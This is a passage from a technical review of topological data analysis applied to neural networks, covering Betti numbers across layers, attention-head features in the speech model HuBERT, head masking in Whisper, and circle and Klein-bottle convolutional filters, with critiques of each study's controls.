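Naitzat, Zhitnikov and Lim (2020), in *Topology of deep neural networks*, asked how the shape of one class changes from layer to layer. They claim that networks work by simplifying each class's topology until it is a single blob without holes.

Their main evidence comes from three artificial datasets with known Betti numbers. One has nine discs inside a larger disc with nine matching holes, another has nine pairs of interlocked solid rings, and the third has nine sets of nested spheres. The team trained fully connected networks with four to ten layers, at least 30 for each design, until the networks classified the training data perfectly and misclassified about 0.01% of new data.

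To compare layers, they linked each point to its nearest neighbours and measured the distance between two points as the number of links between them. This removes differences in overall scale, whereas the distances used by Purvine and colleagues may not. They chose the number of neighbours and the threshold so that the input gave the correct Betti numbers, and used the same values for every layer.

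The Betti numbers nearly always fell to those of a single blob by the last layer. They fell fastest with ReLU and slowest with tanh, a smooth function that maps every number to one between −1 and 1. Naitzat and colleagues explain the difference by pointing out that tanh, in exact arithmetic, never sends two different values to the same one. It can therefore close a hole or join two pieces only because computers round values close to 1 or −1.

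ReLU sends all negative numbers to zero, so it can fold a space. For example, no straight line separates two circles centred at the origin with radii of 1 and 2. Two ReLU units can compute an absolute value, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), and replacing (x, y) with (|x|, |y|) folds each circle into a quarter of a circle. The resulting arcs are no longer loops, and the line x + y = 1.7 separates them.

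The Betti numbers were almost certain to fall by the final layer, because a perfect classifier has to send all members of a class to nearly the same output. How quickly they fall is more informative. Naitzat and colleagues suggest that their findings help explain why ReLU networks perform better than tanh networks. However, every network in the experiments on artificial data, including those with tanh, reached near-perfect accuracy, so a faster fall did not go with better classification there.

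The only image dataset in the study was MNIST. The team reduced each image to 50 numbers with principal component analysis and trained networks with ten layers of ten neurons to distinguish zeros from other digits. The table gives the sum of β0, β1 and β2 for the zeros at three distance thresholds.

| Activation function | Threshold | Input | Layer 1 | Layer 3 | Layer 5 | Layer 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
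| ReLU | 1.5 | 525 | 199 | 27 | 6 | 1 |
| ReLU | 2.5 | 6 | 2 | 6 | 1 | 1 |
| ReLU | 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| tanh | 1.5 | 525 | 408 | 266 | 145 | 9 |
| tanh | 2.5 | 6 | 5 | 1 | 14 | 4 |
| tanh | 3.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The fall is steep at the lowest threshold, but at the highest the zeros already form a single blob before the network processes them. The team used a third of the test images for these calculations, which would include only about 330 zeros, fewer than the 525 features. Nearly all of these features disappear when the threshold rises by one link, and analysts usually treat such short-lived features as noise. The MNIST result therefore reflects how evenly the points are spaced more than it reflects large holes in the set of handwritten zeros.

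With ReLU and the lowest threshold, the first layer alone removed 62% of the features. This fits poorly with the study's conclusion that the first layers mainly stretch and bend the data while later layers change the topology. Three non-image datasets, on pulsars, banknotes and faults in electric motors, also became simpler through the layers. Naitzat and colleagues considered CIFAR-10 and ImageNet largely out of reach for such calculations, so they did not show the effect in convolutional networks.

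*A Quotient Homology Theory of Representation in Neural Networks* (2025) questions the speed of the fall even on the artificial data. It reproduces the rapid decline using smaller samples, but finds that the topology changes much more gradually under a different calculation, which treats inputs as joined only when the network sends them to the same point. The early layers may twist and squeeze a shape so that a method based on nearest neighbours fails to detect holes that are still open.

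Naitzat and colleagues went beyond visualisation by measuring known shapes and repeating every measurement on at least 30 networks. There is good evidence that estimated Betti numbers fall in small, fully connected networks, but much weaker evidence that the early layers remove the holes.

### Clusters without loops

*HOLE* records only connected components (H0) and leaves out loops, on the grounds that class separation depends on how clusters form and merge. Its developers, Athreya and Rosen, say they have not seen a case where loops or higher-dimensional features helped to interpret a classifier. They acknowledge that, for components alone, persistent homology gives essentially the same information as single-linkage clustering, a standard method that repeatedly merges the two closest clusters.

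They also measure distance differently, by the angle between two vectors. They argue that distances between points in very high dimensions become nearly equal, while angles remain informative. Using angles discards the vector lengths that TopoAct uses as its lens.

Most of the tests use ViT-B/16, an image transformer with 96.0% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Athreya and Rosen also studied ResNet-50, with 89.5% accuracy, and a BERT model that finds names in text. For the image networks, they analysed 200 test images, 20 from each class, and scored the clusters with two measures. Purity is the share of images that belong to the majority class of their cluster. Homogeneity is the share that lie in the largest piece of their own class. They chose the distance threshold that maximises

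Q = 0.7 · purity + 0.3 · homogeneity

Homogeneity stayed near its minimum of 0.05 through the early and middle layers, then rose to 0.77 at layer 10 and 0.87 at layer 11, the last. The number of clusters fell from about 199 to 33, and purity stayed above 0.95 throughout. Athreya and Rosen conclude that the class structure consolidates in the final layers.

The scoring rule exaggerates how sudden this is. If each of the 200 images is its own cluster, purity is 1 and homogeneity is 0.05, so Q is 0.715. A clustering with purity 0.8 and homogeneity 0.4 has real class structure, but its Q is only 0.68, so the single-image clusters would score higher. Homogeneity therefore stays at the minimum until some clustering scores above 0.715, and then jumps. Plotting the best homogeneity at a fixed purity would show whether the change is gradual.

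The robustness test compared clean images with noisy ones. Gaussian noise lowered the transformer's accuracy to 91.5%, and its classes merged at smaller distances than with clean images. Turning 10% of the pixels black or white lowered accuracy to 62.0%, and the classes merged at much smaller distances again. The diagrams are consistent with the accuracies, which are enough on their own to show which noise does more damage.

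The compression test is more interesting because accuracy changed less. Storing weights as 8-bit integers lowered accuracy from 96.0% to 94.0%, and homogeneity fell from 0.71 to 0.61 at layer 10 and from 0.85 to 0.80 at layer 11. Athreya and Rosen interpret the lower homogeneity as damage that barely shows in the accuracy figures. However, they also report homogeneity of 0.77 at layer 10 and 0.87 at layer 11 for what appears to be the same uncompressed network, and both sets of figures are averages over three samples of images. If it is the same network, homogeneity varies by 0.06 and 0.02 without any compression, compared with falls of 0.10 and 0.05 after compression. More samples would show whether compression really lowers homogeneity.

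*HOLE* uses clean images and the uncompressed network as its baselines in these tests. The comparisons show that homogeneity changes when the images are corrupted or the network is compressed, so the paper offers measurements as well as pictures. To show that the method adds something, it would need to be compared with another measure on the same vectors, such as the accuracy of a simple classifier trained on each layer.

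### From a branch to a change in the network

Rathore and colleagues suggest that when a branch shows two classes separating at some layer but the network still confuses them, an expert could widen the later layers or add training images of those classes. They tried neither. Athreya and Rosen propose using their diagrams to choose a layer for other tasks or to decide how far to compress a network, and Purvine and colleagues plan to build tools for practitioners. None of these studies changed a network because of a branch or loop. Others may have tried something similar, since Naitzat and colleagues cite a 2018 workshop paper, *M-Boost*, whose title refers to refining networks with topological data analysis.

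Neither branch would be difficult to test. For the horse–deer branch, one could retrain ResNet-18 with extra images of horses and deer, and compare it with a network that received the same number of extra images from random classes. To show that the topology is useful, the test would also need a comparison with a table of the network's most frequent mistakes, which might identify the same two classes. For the leg–face branch, one could remove from layer 4c the direction that separates the two arms and measure which classes lose accuracy. If the network uses that direction to recognise animals by their legs, dogs and horses should lose more accuracy than they do when a random direction with the same variance is removed.

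## Attention heads of the speech model HuBERT, 2022–2023

HuBERT is a transformer that turns recorded speech into a sequence of vectors, one for every 20 milliseconds. It learned by filling in hidden stretches of sound, which requires no transcripts. Researchers usually leave the trained network unchanged and add a small classifier that uses its final vectors to recognise words, speakers or emotions. In *Topological Data Analysis for Speech Processing* (2022), presented at the Interspeech conference in 2023, Tulchinskii, Kuznetsov and colleagues asked whether the attention maps contain useful information that the final vectors miss, and whether topology can show what individual attention heads do.

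The experiments used HuBERT-base, which has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each, so every recording produces 144 attention maps. The model had been trained on 960 hours of English audiobooks, and its weights were left unchanged.

### From an attention map to one number

The method comes from earlier work on text, including the BERT study by Kushnareva, who also worked on this one. For an attention map A, the distance between positions i and j is

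d(i, j) = 1 − max(A_ij, A_ji)

Two positions are close if either attends strongly to the other. The team computed the H0 barcode of these distances and took the mean length of its finite bars. The edges that end these bars form the minimum spanning tree, which connects all positions with the smallest total length, so the mean bar length equals the tree's mean edge length.

Here is a small attention map with four positions. Each row shows how heavily one position draws on the others and on itself.

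| | On 1 | On 2 | On 3 | On 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position 1 | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Position 2 | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Position 3 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.70 |
| Position 4 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.60 | 0.30 |

Positions 1 and 2 attend to each other with weights of 0.8 and 0.6. The distance between them is 1 minus the larger weight, or 0.2. Positions 3 and 4 are 0.3 apart. The shortest link between the two pairs, from position 2 to position 3, has length 0.8. The tree's edges therefore have lengths 0.2, 0.3 and 0.8, and the mean bar length is 1.3 / 3, or about 0.433.

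The team also computed a second version, which treats each row as a point and measures the distance between two rows as the sum of their absolute differences. Two rows are close only when their positions attend to the same places. In the example, rows 1 and 2 are 1.3 apart, although position 1 attends mainly to position 2 and position 2 mainly to position 1. The tree for the rows has edges of 1.0, 1.3 and 1.3, with a mean of 1.2.

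Averaging the tree's edge lengths into one number loses most of the attention map's pattern. All the edges have length 0 both when every position attends only to the next one, which makes the map a diagonal line, and when every position attends only to position 1, which makes it a vertical line. At the other end of the scale, the average is 1 − 1/250 = 0.996 for a head that spreads its weight evenly over 250 positions and 1 for a head in which every position attends only to itself.

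Neither version uses loops, so single-linkage clustering would give essentially the same information, as with *HOLE*. Another useful comparison would be between the mean bar length and a simpler measure, such as the average of the largest weight that each position gives to another. The two numbers should often rise and fall together, because each position's shortest link always belongs to the minimum spanning tree (or ties with one that does).

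### What went into the classifier

The two tree averages give 2 × 144 = 288 topological features per recording. The team also computed four ordinary statistics for each map: the average weight a position gives to itself, to the next position and to the previous one, and the sum of all weights above the diagonal divided by the size of the map. These add 576 features, so two thirds of the 864 "attention features" are not topological.

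A larger set also includes 51 features of the vectors that pass between layers. Some are again mean H0 bar lengths. Others compare each layer with the first and the last using representation topology divergence, which measures how differently two sets of distances connect the same points as the threshold rises.

They trained a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, on these features. The baseline was a linear classifier on HuBERT's final output. In the most useful control, they averaged the vectors of each of the 12 layers over time and used all 12 × 768 = 9,216 numbers as the classifier's input. This control contains no topology but, like the attention features, draws on the whole network.

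The study used two collections of acted emotional speech (IEMOCAP and CREMA-D), real and synthetic voices (ASVspoof 2019), and pairs of clips that may or may not come from the same celebrity (VoxCeleb1). The conference poster by Tulchinskii and colleagues adds a set of spoken digits (FSDD). The two detection tasks use the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the false-alarm and miss rates are equal.

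| Dataset | Measure | Baseline | Averages of all layers | Attention features | All 915 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IEMOCAP | accuracy | 64.9% | 69.4% | 69.7% | 70.0% |
| CREMA-D | accuracy | 71.0% | 76.3% | 79.2% | 80.2% |
| FSDD | accuracy | 99.3% | 97.7% | 98.7% | 99.6% |
| ASVspoof 2019 | error | 6.6% | 1.5% | 2.1% | 1.9% |
| VoxCeleb1 | error | 7.45% | 8.46% | 30.3% | 26.4% |

CREMA-D provides the strongest evidence for the method. The full set of features beats the baseline by 9.1 percentage points, but the averages of all layers account for 5.2 of them. The remaining 3.9 points exceed the reported spread of about one point, so they are probably real, but they may not come from topology. The training split has only about 5,200 clips, fewer than the 9,216 layer averages, so a model trained on those averages is more likely to overfit. Reducing the averages to 915 numbers before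 training would make the comparison fairer.

The team also reported a new record accuracy on CREMA-D, where the previous best was 70.95%. The plain HuBERT baseline already matched the previous best, so the record is partly due to the choice of model.

On IEMOCAP, the advantage over the layer averages was 0.6 points, well within the spread. On ASVspoof, the layer averages did better. On the digits, there was almost no room for improvement.

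The method clearly failed on VoxCeleb1. Tulchinskii and colleagues suggest that the clips were too short, because computational demands made them cut each one to five seconds. The layer averages did not have this limit, so they were computed from more speech. Even so, longer clips seem unlikely to close such a large gap. In the preprint's abstract, the team claimed improvements of about 9% in accuracy and 5% in error on four common datasets. They reduced the number of datasets to two in the published abstract.

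The table doesn't show what the 288 topological features contribute, because it doesn't separate them from the 576 ordinary ones. Training the same classifier on each group alone would show this with very little extra work. The classifier's penalty sets many weights to exactly zero, so listing the features with nonzero weights would be a useful first check.

### What single heads separate

The more interesting part of the study for interpretability takes one head at a time. The team collected all the clips from one synthetic voice system in ASVspoof and an equal number of real clips, and computed the mean bar length of every head for every clip. They then ranked the heads by

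SQ = |m₁ − m₂| / max(σ₁, σ₂)

where m₁ and m₂ are the averages for synthetic and real speech. They call σ₁ and σ₂ variances, but almost certainly mean standard deviations.

The paper describes heads with SQ above 1 as separating the classes well and those with SQ above 3 as separating them very well. These labels are generous, because if both sets of values follow bell curves of equal width, the best threshold misclassifies about 31% of the clips at SQ = 1 and about 7% at SQ = 3.

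For each of the 19 synthetic systems (A01 to A19), several heads had an SQ above 1, and for most systems some heads were above 3. The best head varied by system but was usually in the middle or upper layers. For A14, the best head had an SQ of 3.5 and an error of 0.03%. The worst result was for A19, with an SQ of 1.45 and an error of 36.5%.

These figures do not fit together well. If both groups were normally distributed, SQ = 3.5 should give an error of about 4%, and the error would be close to 0.03% only if one group had almost no spread. SQ = 1.45 should give an error of at most 23%. The real distributions may have unusual shapes, but 0.03 may also be a fraction, which would make the error for A14 3%.

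Choosing the best of 144 heads makes any result look better, especially since the TopoHuBERT team (2023) chose the head and the threshold on the same clips they used to measure the error. But chance alone would not produce separations this large. With 150 clips in each group and no real difference between them, the best of 144 heads would reach an SQ of only about 0.3. A bigger worry is that the two groups of clips may differ in ways unrelated to speech synthesis. The real clips came from the training and validation splits, while the team notes that systems A07 to A19 occur only in the test split. A head could therefore separate these systems' clips from the real ones partly because the speakers are different.

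The results for pairs of speakers are similar but weaker. The TopoHuBERT team's *Separation of a pair of speakers* (2023) reports tests on real speech from ASVspoof, with about 150 clips per speaker. Every pair had several heads with SQ above 1, but no pair had a head with SQ above 3. These results are compatible with the failure on VoxCeleb1 because the tasks are very different. Here the team could pick a new head for each pair, whereas VoxCeleb1 needs features that work for any two of 1,251 people.

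No head separated male from female voices well. The best, head 8 in layer 4, had a separation score of 0.72, which corresponds to an error of about 36% if the values for male and female voices follow bell curves of equal width. Even this result may be partly due to chance, because clips from one person resemble each other, so the number of speakers matters more than the number of clips.

A speaker's sex is not difficult to detect inside a speech network. In *Beyond Transcription*, Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues (2025) trained a linear classifier on the activations of Whisper, OpenAI's speech recogniser, and identified the speaker's gender with 94.6% accuracy at layer 25 of its encoder. HuBERT is a different network, and the task is easier with a classifier that has many inputs than with a threshold on one number. Still, the comparison suggests that the weak result is due more to the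 mean bar length than to what speech networks represent.

Emotions were harder to separate. According to the TopoHuBERT team's *Separation of a pair of emotions* (2023), no head separated most pairs of emotions in IEMOCAP even fairly well. An exception was anger and sadness, which head 4 in layer 2 separated. On the project's main page, however, the team mentions heads that distinguish emotions "in a precise way", with sad and happy as the example.

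For angry clips, head 4 had a narrower diagonal pattern, a tree with fewer branches and a lower mean bar length. Low values went with loud speech and many words per second, and high values with slow speech. This suggests that the head responds to tempo or loudness, which differ between angry and sad speech. Comparing angry and sad clips with the same speaking rate would show whether anything specific to emotion remains.

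### Silence as a rival explanation

Tulchinskii and colleagues attribute the poor result on A19 to its developers having tuned that system on the evaluation data. Silence offers another explanation.

ASVspoof 2019 has a well-known flaw. Real recordings tend to begin and end with silence, whereas text-to-speech systems usually add none. In *Speech is Silver, Silence is Golden*, Müller, Dieckmann and colleagues (2021) trained a small network on only the length of the opening silence, and it reached an error of 15.1%, compared with 50% for guessing. When they trimmed the silence from both ends of the test clips, the error of a detector trained on the original clips rose from 7.35% to 35.3%.

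Zhang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Silence on Speech Anti-Spoofing*, measured how well the share of silence in a clip identifies each system. The error was 1.33% for A14, which generates speech from text, but 46.1% for A19, little better than guessing. A19 converts one real voice into another and leaves the non-speech parts of the recording unchanged, so its clips keep their natural pauses.

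The best heads also did extremely well on A14 and poorly on A19. Two systems are too few to establish a pattern, and the heads had lower errors than the share of silence on both, if the reported 0.03% for A14 is right. If the true figure is 3%, the share of silence had a lower error on A14 than the best of the 144 heads. Plotting the best head's error against the silence error for all 19 systems would be more informative. A06 would be especially useful because it uses the same conversion method as A19 and also leaves pauses unchanged. If A06 is just as hard to separate, tuning on the evaluation data probably doesn't explain the poor result on A19.

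The full classifier must use more than the share of silence. That share alone gives an error of 18.2% on the whole test set, because it fails on all three voice-conversion systems there, while the classifier's 915 features give 1.9%. But pauses contain other clues, such as breathing and background noise. When Zhang and colleagues masked all the speech, leaving a detector only the pauses, its error was still just 6.2%.

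Cutting the silence out of every clip, rerunning HuBERT and recomputing the mean bar lengths would test this directly. A head that still separates A14 from real speech would then be responding to the voice itself. Running an untrained copy of HuBERT on the original clips would be another good control. If its heads also separate the systems, the separation comes from differences in the recordings that survive almost any processing and has little to do with training.

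### Phonemes in a barcode

The poster shows the barcode of a short recording of the phrase "I know it", again for head 4 in layer 2. Frames from the same phoneme, the basic sound unit of speech, join first. The phonemes then merge into the phrase, and the silence joins last. The team present this as a sign that the barcode reflects the hierarchical structure of speech.

This result is easier to relate to the input than most of the branches and loops from image networks, but it comes from one phrase and one head that the team had already singled out. Frames of one phoneme are next to each other in time, so a head that attends mostly to neighbouring frames would join them early whether or not it responds to phonemes. One test would be to shift the phoneme boundaries by a few frames and count how often frames within the shifted segments still join before frames across them. If, over many recordings,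 this happened much more often with the true boundaries, the barcode would reflect something about phonemes.

If silent frames join last, they have long bars, so a recording with more silence will have a higher mean bar length. This head, at least, could therefore separate real from synthetic speech by the amount of silence, without responding to the voice.

The team also compared attention maps with acoustic measurements long used in speech engineering. HuBERT has no built-in step that computes a spectrum, yet in some heads the row-based mean bar length correlated strongly with measures of the spectrum's shape. Other acoustic measures had no such match. The TopoHuBERT team's *Attention meets Power Spectrum* (2023) reports these correlations for all six attention features, including the four ordinary ones, which helps explain what the features measure. A strong correlation for the mean bar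 length would be better evidence that topology adds information if it remained after controlling for the four ordinary features of the same head.

The team also sorted heads into three types, using a non-topological method from earlier research. Global heads spread their attention widely, vertical heads focus on the same few positions from many others, and diagonal heads attend mainly to nearby frames. Lower layers were mostly global and higher layers mostly vertical. Diagonal heads were the most useful for telling anger from sadness by mean bar length, though some global and vertical heads also worked. The classification describes attention patterns more directly than mean bar length, which can be the same for a purely vertical map and a purely diagonal one.

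### Topology of speech after HuBERT

The poster names wav2vec 2.0, another speech transformer, as a possible input for the method but gives results only for HuBERT. There appears to be no comparable later topological study of the attention maps of wav2vec 2.0, Whisper or a dedicated deepfake detector. Ding's (2025) university talk, *A topic in the combination of Large Language Model and Topological Data*, included a part on extending attention-graph features from text to speech.

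Most other work applies topology to the sound itself. *Topological data analysis of human vowels* (2023), for example, uses barcodes of vowel recordings to predict the vowel and the speaker's gender and identity. It compares three ways of representing the signal and finds that they carry complementary information. These results don't show what a network has learned, but they raise the possibility that a barcode from HuBERT's attention only reflects structure already in the audio. *Topological Deep Learning for Speech Data* (2025) builds topological filters into convolutional speech networks.

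Three members of the team that studied HuBERT, Kushnareva, Kuznetsov and Piontkovskaya, later worked on *AudioSAE* (Aparin, Sadekova et al., 2026), which used a different tool, sparse autoencoders, on every encoder layer of HuBERT and Whisper. A sparse autoencoder represents each activation vector as a combination of a few features from a large learned dictionary, in the hope that each feature corresponds to something recognisable, such as laughter or whispering. More than half of the features reappeared when the researchers retrained the autoencoder from a different random starting point. They could erase a concept by removing 19–27% of the features. Changing features also reduced Whisper's false detections of speech by 70%, with almost no loss of transcription accuracy.

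The HuBERT study shows that a number computed from a head differs between two groups of recordings, but the team did not switch off any head to see what changed.

### What happens when researchers change a head

The speech recognition model Whisper often writes words when it receives noise without speech. Glazer and colleagues trained linear classifiers to separate speech from non-speech using the activations of Whisper's decoder, the part that writes the text. They chose non-speech clips for which Whisper had produced coherent words, and the classifiers were 100% accurate from layer 10 to layer 28. The decoder's activations therefore contained the information that these clips were not speech, but Whisper transcribed them anyway. Similarly, a HuBERT head whose mean bar length separates synthetic from real voices is evidence that the information is present, but not that HuBERT uses it.

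In *Calm-Whisper*, Wang, Alhmoud and colleagues (2025) played the recogniser 8,732 clips of city noise and counted how often it wrote any text. They then masked the decoder's self-attention heads, which connect each word to earlier ones, by head number from 0 to 19. Masking one number at a time reduced the false transcriptions for eight numbers and increased them for the other twelve. The results for combinations of numbers follow, with the word error rate on clean speech as a measure of the damage.

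| Masked heads | Noise clips with text | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| none | 99.97% | 2.12% |
| 6 and 11 | 57.08% | 2.37% |
| 1 and 11 | 70.03% | 3.80% |
| 1 and 6 | 50.16% | 5.70% |
| 1, 6 and 11 | 24.10% | 3.57% |
| 0, 1, 6 and 11 | 28.91% | 15.87% |

Wang and colleagues say that 3 of 20 heads cause over 75% of the hallucinations. The decoder has 20 heads in each of its 32 layers, and when the team later retrained "three heads", they retrained the heads with those three numbers in every layer. The claim therefore seems to concern 96 of 640 heads. Heads with the same number in different layers have nothing in particular in common, so the result is much coarser than "3 of 20" suggests.

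Because heads interact, ranking them one by one can mislead. Masking head 1 alone worked better than masking heads 1 and 11 together, and adding head 0 to the best three made the results in both columns worse. Ranking HuBERT heads by SQ would miss such effects even if every separation in the ranking were genuine.

Retraining the heads with these three numbers on noise for five passes, instead of masking them, reduced the share of noise clips with text to 15.5% and raised the word error rate only to 2.19%. This doesn't prove that the problem was in those heads, because changes to several parts of the network can evidently suppress the false text. *AURA* (2026) edits activations without selecting heads first. After 15 passes, it reduced the rate of false text to 1.94% with a word error rate of 2.29%, while the same study's own version of three-head retraining reached 2.10% for both. *Whisper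 Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (Aparin, Popov and colleagues, 2026) reduced the rate from 86.9% to 27.3% by changing features in the encoder.

Glazer and colleagues found a more local effect. They collected 102 recordings that tend to make Whisper repeat itself endlessly, and replaced the activations of one decoder component at a time with those from a recording without repetition. Changing the cross-attention in layer 23, through which the decoder draws on the audio, fixed 76% of the cases. Targeting only cross-attention head 13 in layer 18 reduced repetition by 78.1%. Changing self-attention or the layers between attention steps had no measurable effect, which serves as a control. As in the HuBERT study, the best head was chosen from many, here 640, so its effect on new recordings may be smaller. The result does show that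 altering this head changes what Whisper writes, which a separation score does not show.

A similar experiment on HuBERT would be simple, except that it would need a separate detector that uses HuBERT's final vectors, because HuBERT was not trained to detect synthetic voices and has no output of its own for that task. One could mask the head with the highest SQ for A14, retrain only the small classifier on top, and measure how much worse it becomes at recognising A14. For comparison, one could mask random heads from the same layer, and also the head that ranks highest on an ordinary statistic, such as average attention to the next frame. If masking the head chosen by mean bar length worsened recognition more than either comparison, the topological method would have found a head that the detector relies on.

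## Filters built from topological shapes, in image networks and then in speech networks

Researchers can build a topological structure into a network, the opposite of removing one by masking an attention head. They set a layer's filters to points on a circle or a Klein bottle, keep them fixed while the rest of the network trains, and check whether the network learns faster, needs fewer images or handles unfamiliar ones better. Freezing any set of filters changes how a network trains, so an improvement can be credited to the shape only if its filters outperform other frozen filters.

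### A fixed circle of edges, 2018

Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson trained three versions of their digit network on MNIST. The first had its 64 first-layer filters fixed as edges spread around the primary circle, the second had them fixed at random values, and the third trained normally. All reached about 99% accuracy on MNIST. They then tested each version on 26,032 house-number images from SVHN, shrunk to 28×28 pixels and converted to greyscale. Averaged over three runs, the circle networks classified 28% correctly, the random ones 12% and the ordinary ones 11%.

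House numbers contain so many 1s that always answering "1" would score nearly 20% on these images, compared with 10% for guessing at random among the ten digits. Only the circle networks did better than always answering "1", and only slightly.

The gap between 28% and 12% is still large, but it may not come from the circle. The nine weights of every edge filter add up to zero, so brightening a whole patch by a constant amount leaves the filter's output unchanged. Random filters rarely have this property. MNIST digits are white on black, while SVHN has grey backgrounds and both light and dark digits, so a layer unaffected by overall brightness should transfer better whatever shape its filters form. Subtracting the mean from each random filter would have given the random filters the same advantage. Fixing the layer to copies of just four filters, the two gradients X and Y and their negatives,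 would have helped show whether the directions in between contribute anything.

In another experiment, the team let the first layer train and gave it extra inputs. At every pixel, they appended the responses of 64 fixed filters to the pixel's own value. With filters from the primary circle, training was 2 times faster on MNIST and 3.5 times faster on SVHN. Filters from the Klein bottle helped less, and random filters helped least.

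This speed-up is weak evidence for the circle. Every circle filter is cos θ · X + sin θ · Y, and the appended numbers enter the first layer without passing through a ReLU, so all 64 are weighted sums of the same two responses. Under plain gradient descent from normally distributed starting weights, the network would train the same way with only two extra numbers, the responses of X and Y, each multiplied by √32 (the squares of 64 evenly spaced cosines add up to 32). The digit networks used Adam, a variant of gradient descent that rescales every step, so the match would be approximate. The experiment shows that brightness gradients are a useful input, but it can't distinguish a circle of edge filters from a pair of them.

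### Layers shaped like a circle or a Klein bottle

Love, Filippenko and colleagues, again including Carlsson, turned these trials into a general design with two kinds of layer in *Topological Convolutional Layers for Deep Learning* (2023). Most of their image networks use one layer of each kind, with 64 channels per layer.

The first kind of layer has fixed filters. In a circle-filter layer, the filters are edges at evenly spaced angles. A Klein-filter layer also includes lines and patterns intermediate between edges and lines. The formula for the Klein bottle of patches gives a value at every point of a square. To make a 3×3 filter, Love and colleagues divide the square into nine cells and integrate the formula over each cell.

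Their published definition does not subtract the mean afterwards, although the patch study did. This changes the line filters but not the edge filters. For a dark vertical line, the formula's averages over the three columns of cells are −0.04, −0.93 and −0.04. All the weights have the same sign, so the filter responds to plain brightness as well as to lines. With the mean subtracted, the columns would be 0.30, −0.59 and 0.30, and uniform brightness would have no effect.

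The second kind of layer restricts which input channels each output channel can use. Every input and output channel gets a label, which is a point on the circle or the Klein bottle. If two labels are further apart than a chosen threshold, the weights between those channels stay at zero. The remaining weights start at random values and train normally.

Suppose, for example, that 64 labels are evenly spaced around a circle and the threshold is 45 degrees. Neighbouring labels are 5.6 degrees apart, so each output channel draws on 17 input channels, its own position and eight on either side. The layer then has 64 × 17 × 9 = 9,792 trainable weights instead of 36,864. On the Klein bottle, the distance between two labels is the difference between their patterns,

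d(p, q) = √( ∫∫ (p(x, y) − q(x, y))² dx dy )

where the integral runs over the square.

Love and colleagues argue that such networks are easier to interpret. With a handwritten 5 as input, each circle filter marks the parts of the stroke that have an edge at its angle, whereas some of the filters an ordinary network learns have no obvious description. This advantage is limited to the fixed layer. In the restricted layer, a label determines where a channel gets its input, but after training the channel may respond to something quite different from the labelled pattern. Love and colleagues leave a quantitative test of interpretability to future work.

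For video, they let the patterns move. Three numbers describe a still pattern, its two Klein bottle angles and a shift r across the patch, and three more describe how fast each of these changes. At time t, the video filter shows the pattern with parameters

(θ1 + tu, θ2 + tv, r + tw)

Even a coarse grid, with four values for each angle and three for each of the other numbers, gives 4² × 3⁴ = 1,296 filters. To save computation, Love and colleagues kept five families: patterns that stand still, slide in either direction or rotate in either direction. Nobody had measured the shape of video patches. They say they reached this space by mathematical reasoning alone, and count that as a strength of the approach.

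### Gains in accuracy and transfer

| Study | Trained on | Tested on | Fixed shape | Ordinary network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brüel Gabrielsson and Carlsson | MNIST | SVHN | 28% | 11% |
| Love and colleagues | MNIST | SVHN | 30% | 10% |
| Love and colleagues | SVHN | MNIST | over 60% | plotted only |
| Love and colleagues | UCF-101 video | UCF-101, held-out clips | 70% | 55% |
| Love and colleagues | KTH video | Weizmann video | about 65% | about 52% |

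The 2023 digit results come from networks with a Klein-filter layer followed by a layer restricted by Klein bottle distance. These networks score only two points higher on SVHN than the 2018 networks with a simple circle of edges, though the two figures are hard to compare because the training differed. An ordinary network trained on SVHN and tested on MNIST had already reached 54% in 2018. The special layers also helped networks generalize between two collections of cat and dog photographs, but less than they did with digits.

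Love and colleagues also trained networks on only 1,000 images. Networks with a Klein-filter layer did better than ordinary networks on all three digit collections. The gains were larger on SVHN and USPS (a set of low-resolution handwritten digits) than on MNIST. One would expect fixed filters to help here, because a network with few examples has little to learn its own filters from.

The digit transfer comparison is somewhat unfair to the ordinary networks. All networks in these tests trained for five epochs in batches of 100 images, using Adam with a learning rate of 0.00001. For MNIST that is about 3,500 steps, compared with 40,000 batches in the 2018 trials. Adam changes a weight by roughly the learning rate at each step, so a weight could move by about 0.035, while the random starting weights of a 3×3 filter are usually around 0.2. The ordinary first layer would therefore have stayed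 close to its random starting point, which makes the test closer to a comparison of good fixed filters with random ones. The team used the same learning rate for all networks, the highest power of ten at which they all trained properly. Tuning each network separately would have been fairer to the ordinary ones.

The noise experiment has a similar problem. Love and colleagues gave every MNIST digit class its own brightness offset and noise level, so all the 3s might be slightly brighter than all the 7s. An ordinary network can learn the offset instead of the digit, and then fail on clean images. The networks with special layers did much better over a wide range of noise settings, and after long training those with circle filters were least affected by the noise. The team attribute this to smoothing by the fixed filters, but a simpler explanation is that the weights of a circle filter add up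 to zero, so a constant offset changes its output only at the image border. Any filters with this property would resist the offset equally well.

The strongest evidence for the design comes from a shuffling test on CIFAR-10. The team trained ten networks whose second layer linked only channels with nearby labels on the Klein bottle, and ten with the same number of links placed at random. Both groups had the same Klein filters in the first layer. The randomly linked networks still learned, but more slowly and less reliably. Since the groups differed only in how the links were arranged, the test shows that linking channels with similar filters is better than linking arbitrary ones.

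This result does not show that the surface has to be a Klein bottle. Similar filters have similar outputs, and a layer that combines similar outputs may do well whatever larger shape the filters form. To test whether the shape matters, one could keep the same filters but link them as if the surface were a torus, which joins the two ends of the tube without the reversal. This would change only the links across the join. If the networks learned just as well, the benefit would not depend on the Klein bottle.

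The video results look impressive, but they don't include a comparison with other fixed filters. On UCF-101, a collection of 13,320 clips of 101 human actions, both networks had 12 convolutional layers and differed only in the first. Each filter in that layer spans five time steps and 11×11 pixels, so the ordinary network has to learn 605 weights per filter for each input channel from about 8,900 clips. Any sensible fixed filters might prevent overfitting here. The length of training is also unclear, since the text reports accuracy after 100 epochs but the list of settings gives 5.

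The Weizmann test is too small to be strong evidence. It has 29 clips of people running, walking or waving, so 65% is about 19 correct and 52% is about 15.

### Topology or good edge detectors

Engineers used banks of edge and line detectors long before anyone found a Klein bottle in photographs. A common type is the Gabor filter, a striped wave that fades towards the edges of the patch:

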